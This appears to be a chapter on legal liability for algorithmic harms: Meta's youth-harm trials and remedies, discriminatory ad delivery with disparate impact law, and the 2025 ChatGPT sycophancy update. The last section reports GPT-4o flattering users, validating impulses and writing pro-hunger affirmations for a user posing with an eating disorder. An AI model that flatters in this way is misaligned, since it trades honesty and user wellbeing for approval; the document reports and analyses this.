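| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | Meta adds them without changing the post |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month in total | No separate reason |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change | They are closely tied to content, and Meta's rivals use them too |
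| Algorithms that choose and rank content | No change | The state's requests were vague, would disrupt the business and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 |

The first order in the table restricts what an algorithm may do, even though Biedscheid wrote that he was granting no relief on the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms. The order limits one kind of result without changing the algorithm's objective. In the invented example, Meta would have to remove the 14-year-old from the list before ranking accounts for any adult stranger. The system would then recommend the cooking page to both adults and could still maximize engagement.

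A ban of this kind works well if the court can name the harmful result in advance, but it does nothing about patterns that nobody has noticed yet, and a system still tuned for engagement will keep producing them. A system that cannot send notifications after 10 p.m., for example, may learn to send more at 9:55. The limit on hours differs a little because it caps part of what Meta is trying to increase. But 90 hours a month is about three hours a day, and below that level Meta has as much reason as before to increase use.

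The state was partly to blame for the gap. Biedscheid called its requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational", and he refused to appoint a safety monitor who would have had to decide which harms to measure and how much of each to tolerate. He was willing to order a numerical target where he had a number to work with, and required Meta to improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% by the end of the five years. The state might have done better to request a similar target for recommendations, such as a maximum share of teenagers who report unwanted contact from adults. That would have met the complaint about vagueness and let Meta decide how to reorganize its feed, which might have reduced the constitutional problem.

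He was also reluctant to put Meta alone at a disadvantage. The case did not involve TikTok, Snap or YouTube, and he expected that strict limits on Meta alone would send teenagers to its competitors. That is a sensible concern about a remedy, but it makes a harmful practice harder for a court to stop once a whole industry has adopted it.

Biedscheid ordered warnings for the features he would not change. Minors must see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and new users under 18 must see an information screen every day for their first 30 days. These warnings look inadequate given his own conclusion that many people cannot resist starting to scroll and find it very difficult to stop. Such people need a different feed more than they need a link to safety information.

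The order on Meta's AI chatbots was firmer and requires the company to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualized conversations with them. Meta had spent much of the trial showing how cleverly teenagers evade its age checks, and then, in Biedscheid's words, "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed. He held that harmful misuse of a chatbot was to be expected. The same reasoning applies to any company that has seen users get around one safeguard and then claims it could not have foreseen them getting around another.

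### How knowledge doubled one woman's damages

The Los Angeles case concerned injuries to one person, Kaley (K.G.M. in court papers). Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she began watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram at 11, two years below its minimum age. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She was 20 when the case went to trial.

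Kaley's lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino" and focused on infinite scrolling, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, partly to avoid Section 230. After a five-week trial, the jury voted 10–2 against both companies, finding that they were negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

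The first $3 million of the award required proof only of carelessness. Another $3 million was punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior person must have taken part in that conduct or approved it, so the punitive damages depended on evidence of what executives knew.

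Some of the documents that attracted the most attention are better evidence of this than others. In one, a Meta employee wrote that to "win big" with teenagers, the company must bring them in "as tweens". Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. These documents prove that Meta wanted young users and knew it had users below its own age limit, but not that anyone thought Instagram was making those children ill. To prove that, Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, relied in his closing argument on documents about what senior people at both companies knew of the harm.

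In his testimony to the jury, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked why people would keep using a product if they were not "having a good experience". Engagement objectives rest on the same assumption, that continued use reflects a good experience, but it is least reliable for people who find a product hard to put down. By the time he testified, Meta's own researchers had spent years studying such users.

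A $6 million award is tiny for companies worth trillions, and Lanier had expected more. But the case was a bellwether, a test that helps both sides value about 2,000 similar claims. At $6 million each, those claims would cost about $12 billion, although many would fail or settle for less.

### Whether the platforms caused the harm

Meta's main factual defense in both states was that something else had made these young people unwell. In Los Angeles, the companies pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor", which did not require them to be the only cause or even the main one. The apps could meet that test even if the plaintiff already had serious problems.

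New Mexico had to prove its case for a whole population. Its expert Zachary Ward analyzed a 2023 state survey of students, adjusting for the other influences it recorded. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among those with any mental health concern, he estimated the proportion at 21%. His estimates were 26% for depression and 40% for disordered eating among middle schoolers.

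Such estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. Unhappy teenagers may use their phones more because they are unhappy, and a survey taken at one moment cannot easily distinguish this from phone use making them unhappy. Ward also read the wider medical literature, and the psychologist Jean Twenge, another expert, testified that people who cut down on social media in experiments became less lonely and depressed. Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought their standard was too strict because it excluded relevant evidence. A civil court does not need definitive proof, so he was entitled to find for the state, but the precise percentages deserve less confidence than the conclusion that there was some effect.

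Ward's figures were also for social media in general. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The state's own representative testified that Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's intimate images. Biedscheid answered that several polluters can each be liable for the same dirty air. He relied on school officials who had named Instagram as the largest source of trouble. Their view is useful evidence about bullying and distraction but fairly weak evidence about depression.

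Meta was better placed than anyone to settle the question, because it can send fewer notifications to a random group of teenagers for a year and ask them how they are sleeping. Such an experiment would provide stronger evidence than any survey. Courts could reasonably be less patient when the only party able to produce strong evidence complains that the evidence is weak, though they should be careful not to punish a company merely for having run no experiment on children.

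### Appeals and settlements

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over Kaley's trial, refused in June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Google said YouTube planned to appeal too, and Meta also intended to challenge the New Mexico jury's verdict.

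No second Los Angeles jury has decided a case. Two more teenagers, from Illinois and Mississippi, were due to go to trial together in the autumn. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta settled with both teenagers by October 30. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled during jury selection, which ended the trial. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

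By far the largest agreement came on August 26, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta settled with 51 states and territories, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) puts Meta's minimum payment at $12.1 billion over ten years, with $5 billion more if other major platforms adopt comparable protections. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not list New Mexico among the states that joined.

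Meta agreed to measures that Biedscheid had refused to order three weeks earlier. Users under 18 will be able to choose a feed that no algorithm has personalized. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Teenagers will get two hours a day by default, and only a parent can lift the limit. If competing platforms accept similar terms, the limit will fall to one hour and a nighttime block will grow from six hours to nine.

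A company can agree to terms that a court might lack the power to impose, so the settlement avoided the constitutional questions. But it doesn't require Meta to stop tuning its ordinary feed for engagement. Teenagers have to ask for a feed that isn't tuned this way, and those who can't stop scrolling may be the least likely to ask.

EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement does not directly affect the thousands of cases brought by individuals and school districts. Kaley's case may therefore let a higher court decide whether a jury can hold a platform liable for the design of a feed of other people's content. In New Mexico, the five-year term of Biedscheid's orders will pause during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

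## Facebook's job and housing ads: discrimination produced by ad delivery

A platform can also harm people by not showing them something. A woman who never sees an ad for a mechanic's job does not know she missed it, and the employer may have hoped she would apply. Since 2019, researchers have found that Facebook's advertising system can produce such gaps in who sees an ad even when the advertiser asks to reach everyone. American discrimination law can hold a company liable for these gaps without proof of intent, but only in some fields. The federal government has been abandoning cases that don't depend on intent since April 2025.

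### How an ad auction picks the audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks on a link. Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever a space opens on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person, and the ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

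Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants. It is a proxy objective for how useful the ad would be to that person. Facebook usually also sets the bids and spends the budget on the advertiser's behalf.

Suppose an employer targets every adult in a city and bids $2 per click. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the quality score.

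| Viewer | Chance of a click | Job ad's score | Best rival ad's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 1.0% | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents | Job ad |
| A woman, if women click less | 0.8% | 1.6 cents | 1.8 cents | Rival ad |
| A woman, if rivals pay more to reach women | 1.2% | 2.4 cents | 2.5 cents | Rival ad |

If women are slightly less likely to click, they miss the ad, because an auction has only one winner. They can also miss it when they are more interested than men, if shops and cosmetics companies outbid the employer. Real predictions and prices vary from person to person, so a real ad reaches both sexes, but unevenly. In both cases, the employer asked to reach everyone, and nobody at Facebook made a decision about women.

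### What happened when researchers targeted everyone

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that was meant to reach men and women equally. It ran in 191 countries, and Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. The gap arose because showing ads to women costs more. Many advertisers want to reach young women, especially those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary from the Lazaridis Institute, and this demand raises the price. A system that spends a budget efficiently therefore shows the ad to more men, because their views are cheaper.

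In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. An employer's ad could therefore reach proportionally fewer women simply because its budget was small.

The researchers then held the budget and target audience constant and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad went to an audience that was over 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad to one that was over 90% female. The picture affected who saw the ad far more than the text did. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

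The speed of the change suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the picture without waiting for people's responses. To check, the researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Across all American users, the hidden male pictures still reached an audience about 60% male, and the hidden female ones about 45% male. Viewers could not have been reacting to the subjects, so the difference must have come from Facebook's predictions.

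The last experiments used ads for real job listings and homes. The team advertised eleven kinds of work with the same targeting, budget and timing, so all the ads faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook does not report the race of an audience, so the team uploaded lists of North Carolina voters with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, then inferred each viewer's race from the location of the view.

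Some housing ads reached an audience over 72% Black and others only 51%. A generic ad that linked to Google also reached an audience toward the upper end of that range, so even a neutral ad's audience was not half Black and half white. The difference between two housing ads' audiences is therefore better evidence of steering than the distance of either from 50%. The researchers tested only their own ads, which they had set up to attract clicks, so they could not measure the skew across all job and housing ads on Facebook.

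Later tests found similar patterns. The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in several countries in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that 90.9% of the people who saw ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, were men, while 78.6% of those who saw ads for jobs such as preschool teacher were women. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) applied the method to college ads and also found a racial skew.

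### Disparate impact in three steps

*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had confined its Black workers in North Carolina to the lowest-paid department, then began to require a high school diploma or aptitude tests for better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement measured ability to do the work, and employees without diplomas had been doing it well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups.

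Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the court held by five votes to four that it applies to housing as well. A case has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. In employment, it must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
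3. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the need with less disparity.

*Inclusive Communities* made the first step hard to meet. A Dallas nonprofit had complained that Texas awarded most tax credits for low-income housing to projects in Black neighborhoods. Justice Kennedy wrote that statistics alone were not enough and that courts must insist on "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity. The nonprofit later lost because it had not identified a policy that caused the pattern.

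The experiments on ad delivery are unusually good evidence of cause. Ali and colleagues changed only the content of the ads and kept the advertiser's other choices the same, which leaves Facebook's predictions as the explanation. Facebook could object that "the algorithm" is too broad to count as a particular practice. The employment statute partly answers this objection because it lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated, and a trained model fits that description well. A claimant would still have to show a disparity in how Facebook delivered real ads from employers and landlords, and Meta holds most of that data.

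Facebook's best-known justification is relevance, meaning that people see ads that interest them and advertisers do not pay for views that get no response. Few people would object to this for entertainment ads. Ali and colleagues' ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and their ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white. But clicking on a job ad does not show that someone can do the job. In 2021, Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. The two jobs required about the same qualifications, so differences in qualifications could not explain why Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women.

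Cost is a more serious defense. If it costs more to show ads to women, a small employer that insists on an equal audience will reach fewer people. Kennedy wrote that businesses need room to consider market factors, and a court might accept a real saving as a justification even if it would not accept it as proof of a good match. The case would then depend on the third step and on how much it costs to even out an audience.

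### Disparate treatment and the use of sex as an input

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait. It requires a discriminatory reason, but that reason need not be dislike. An employer that keeps women out of dangerous work to protect them still treats them differently because of their sex.

Whether a model discriminates in this sense may therefore depend on what data engineers give it. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court ruled that a woman could sue under a state law that required her to prove intentional discrimination. She alleged that she missed life insurance ads because Facebook's tools directly used her age and sex. A model that receives no information on sex but learns from shopping and browsing data to favor men can produce the same audience, and a claimant would have much less evidence of intent.

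Knowing about a harm also matters less in discrimination law than in the other cases. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state's preference for hiring veterans, over 98% of whom were men. Lawmakers knew whom the preference would exclude, but the court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts also use its definition of intent under civil rights statutes. A company that reads a report on its lopsided ads and changes nothing has therefore not necessarily committed disparate treatment, though its inaction could help to prove it. The same report would be far more damaging to a company accused of maintaining a nuisance. Plaintiffs who challenge patterns that nobody planned rely mostly on disparate impact.

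### From the 2019 charge to a settlement

In March 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the federal Fair Housing Act, formally charged Facebook with discrimination. Part of the charge concerned choices that people made. Advertisers could, for example, exclude users whom Facebook had linked with interests such as "Hijab Fashion" or "Hispanic Culture", according to the government's later complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook settles lawsuit stemming from HUD discrimination complaint*. HUD also alleged that the delivery system could keep an ad from reaching a broad audience even if the advertiser wanted one. Facebook replied that the agency had "no evidence" about delivery. Within weeks, Ali and colleagues published evidence about delivery.

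Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department. The department sued and settled on the same day in June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Act. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the disparate treatment claim was that Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. The disparate impact claim was that the algorithms affected people differently depending on their group. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022), and because the case settled, no court decided whether either theory was right.

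Meta paid $115,054, the most the Act allowed but a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to correct its delivery of housing ads. If the government had found that system inadequate, the agreement would have ended and the lawsuit would have gone ahead.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

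Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. The system calculates each group's share of all ad views within the advertiser's target audience over the past 30 days, then its share of views of this particular ad. The *variance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two shares. If men and women each received 50% of all views, but men received 40% of the views of this ad and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. This means 10% of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to remove the difference.

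When the variance is too high, the VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for some viewers by applying a multiplier. In the invented auction, the job ad scored 1.6 cents for a woman who was less likely to click, and lost to a rival at 1.8 cents. A multiplier of 1.15 would lift its score to 1.84 cents, enough to win. The part of the system that chooses the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's sex or race. It is trained on past data to predict whether a higher or lower bid is likely to reduce the variance. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes when it measures variance.

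*Coverage* is the share of housing ads whose variance is below a limit. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives the following May to August 2024 results for ads with more than 1,000 views.

| Variance limit | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
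| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so it could check the arithmetic much better than the underlying counts.

### What the audits of the new system found

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside by running 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical except that the researchers labeled one as housing, which turned the VRS on. They spent $20 on each ad and ran it for a day. In all 18 pairs that measured race, racial variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. With the VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. Variance by sex was mostly small even without the VRS.

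The size of that improvement may be overstated. Outsiders cannot see the baseline Meta uses, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the VRS turned on, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The experiment still shows that very different ads reached similar audiences once the system was running, which is what the settlement was meant to achieve.

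The VRS also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad. Lawyers and researchers call this leveling down, because it closes a gap by taking from the group that had more without giving anything to the group that had less.

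Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it had much less effect on them. The hair-product ad's audience was 43% to 44% Black when the researchers labeled the ad as housing, 55% to 60% when they labeled it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% with no correction. This comparison used only one product, so it cannot measure the whole program, but it suggests that Meta corrected delivery most for the ads a court could check.

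The settlement's measure also has loopholes. It counts views, not people, so a system that shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, regardless of how many views the ad gets. Using political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta left the most-viewed 19% of ads uncorrected, as the 81% target for race would permit, about 79% of views would go uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had used either loophole. But variance is a proxy objective, and a system could improve its score while fewer women learned about a home. A later settlement should count the people reached and forbid any fall in that number.

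Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost advertisers less. That is valuable evidence for a claimant at the third step of a disparate impact case, because a defendant can otherwise argue that fairness is too expensive. The comparison does not show that splitting the budget costs no more than uncorrected delivery.

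But splitting a budget by race or sex means using race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city committed disparate treatment when it discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. An employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The VRS formally avoids this problem by keeping protected traits out of each bidding decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes, though, that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. A company that corrects an optimizer may have to choose between a transparent method that invites disparate treatment claims and an obscure one that is harder to audit.

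### The Dutch ruling and a duty to look

European law has a similar concept, *indirect discrimination*, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied it to Facebook's job ads. Global Witness and the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint, relying on the tests with mechanics and preschool teachers. Those tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta's Irish subsidiary had to rebut. The subsidiary acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, did not refute that this could promote stereotyping.

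The Institute also held that Meta had to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and neutralize the effect, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, an account by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Meta had not shown that it did so. Under this rule, as under the testing duty that the SEC proposed for investment software and then withdrew, a company does not benefit from failing to measure its software's effects.

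The ruling does not bind Meta, but a Dutch court hearing the same dispute would have to consider it. France's rights watchdog reached the same conclusion about Facebook's job ads in October 2025. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

In the most important American case since the settlement, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users (*ERC v. Meta Complaint*, 2025). The group sued under the city's consumer protection law, which treats a violation of the D.C. Human Rights Act as an unlawful trade practice.

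Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let the whole case proceed in July 2025. At this stage, she had to assume that the group's factual claims were true. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she agreed that a disparate impact claim needs an identifiable practice and held that using the delivery algorithm to steer ads was one. Meta also argued that the group had not alleged an *unjustified* disparity. Williams discussed only the link between the algorithm and the disparity, so the arguments over business need and alternatives remain undecided.

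Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that the disparate treatment theory also survived. The Equal Rights Center claims that Meta steers ads based on users' actual or perceived race or on proxies for it. Proving that will require evidence of what the model uses and why, whereas the disparate impact claim can rest mainly on results.

Meta told users that it matches ads to them by relevance and value. In a separate claim, the group says this was misleading because race was also a factor. This claim does not require a finding of discrimination. The D.C. provisions at issue, like the Australian law that Trivago broke, require neither intent nor proof that anyone was deceived.

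Williams also rejected Meta's defense under Section 230. She reasoned that the harm came from where Meta sent the ads, not from what they said. That reasoning is more convincing here than in disputes over feeds, because an ad for a public college is harmless in itself and the complaint would be the same for any ad that described a valuable opportunity.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority, reassess pending ones and review existing court orders that relied on the doctrine. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination, gave its staff until the end of September to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. In November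 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the doctrine from its rules on credit. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

Housing ads had some protection because the settlement was already a court judgment. The court's oversight was set to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

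An executive order can change what federal agencies do, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The coverage of federal law varies widely by field.

| Field | Federal law | Liability without proof of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, color, sex, religion, national origin | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes, in the text of the statute since 1991 |
| Jobs: age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees, but several appeals courts have refused it to job applicants |
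| Jobs: disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed; lower courts have often assumed it, and the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Schools and other recipients of federal money: race | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Not in private suits, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |
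| Contracts: race | Section 1981 | No |

A law against employment discrimination may not cover the platform that delivers job ads. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and Meta can argue that it is none of these when it delivers someone else's ad. The group Real Women in Trucking challenged Meta's delivery of job ads in a 2022 filing with the EEOC. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022) quotes the group's comparison of the algorithm to recruiters in the 1960s who labeled jobs "Male" or "Female". The employer who placed the ad is plainly covered but may not know whom the platform left out. Vendors of hiring software raise a similar question about who is responsible.

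Private plaintiffs can still sue. Their main difficulty is that people rarely know which ads they missed. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Co.* (2025), a federal appeals court dismissed a woman's suit over apartment ads that landlords had aimed at younger people, because she had not shown a personal injury. The Equal Rights Center avoided this problem by suing in a local court under a statute that lets public interest groups act on behalf of consumers. Lawyers also have less reason to take disparate impact cases under Title VII, because it allows no compensatory or punitive damages for them.

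States can fill part of the gap. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, expressly mention software that directs job ads to particular groups. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment if it has the effect of discriminating. These laws may also face challenges, because the executive order told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

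### The arguments over liability without intent

The order's main objection is that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes. Companies then protect themselves by balancing their results by race or sex, which treats people as members of groups. Justice Scalia raised a version of this concern in *Ricci*, warning that disparate impact law might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The VRS is an example of such balancing, because it has numerical targets for sex and race and meets them by changing who sees an ad.

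"Near insurmountable" is an exaggeration as a description of the law. The Dallas nonprofit lost at the first step, and even when a plaintiff passes that step, the company may still justify its practice. The pressure on companies that want to avoid a lawsuit is more real, especially when a correction reduces the total number of people who hear about a home.

Defenders of the doctrine answer that it removes needless obstacles and catches bias that employers have learned to hide. Duke Power openly excluded Black workers until the law forbade it, then adopted requirements that excluded most of them and did not predict job performance. The argument is stronger for optimized software, because there may be no hidden motive to uncover. An auction that sends ads for cashier jobs to women and ads for lumber jobs to men would pass almost any test of intent if engineers kept sex out of the inputs.

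Both sides' concerns apply to the remedy as much as to liability. A company could, for instance, stop using predicted clicks to rank job ads and compare the results, without setting a target for any group. This would address the part of the skew that came from the platform's own predictions, and opponents of group targets would have less to object to. It would not fix a skew caused by the price of showing ads to women, which might need a direct correction.

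## ChatGPT's flattery: a chatbot tuned on user approval

For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT behaved much like the hypothetical assistant that learned to flatter. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update and published two accounts of what went wrong. Plaintiffs now blame GPT-4o's flattery for delusions and suicide, but their lawsuits cover a much longer period than those few days.

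### How a thumbs-up became a reward

OpenAI finishes training its chat models with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

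Using these ratings as a reward signal seemed reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

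Small changes can combine in this way even if each one looks harmless. Suppose candid replies start 3 points ahead of flattering ones, and each of three changes gives flattering replies 1.2 points. Candid replies stay ahead after any one or two of the changes, but all three together put flattering replies ahead by 0.6 points, and training then pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so its best chance to catch the problem was when it tested the combined model.

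The flattery could be dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

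| Check | What it looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at math, coding and chat, and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testers | Whether the model seems helpful and respectful in use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
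| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The trial with users could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used as a reward signal in training. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, a test of approval will show an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day. OpenAI used these return visits to help judge the finished model, whereas the invented company in the worked example rewarded them directly.

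None of the checks before release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the release process. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and their doubts were vague. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over those doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

### What OpenAI chose and when it had notice

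OpenAI chose to add the thumbs signal, decided how much weight to give it, and released the model despite the testers' doubts. By its own account, it did not choose the flattery, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. This makes the episode one of the clearest public examples of an unplanned conflict, although OpenAI wrote both accounts itself while under heavy criticism, and internal documents could contradict them.

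The company had some notice before the release. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." Sharma, Tong and colleagues had also reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A developer who began rewarding users' approval in 2025 therefore had good reason to test for flattery in particular. Failing to do so looks like negligence. Recklessness would be harder to prove, because the testers had not identified flattery as the problem and the other results were good.

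The case for OpenAI is stronger once it recognized the problem, because it acted quickly and did not knowingly let a harmful pattern continue. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

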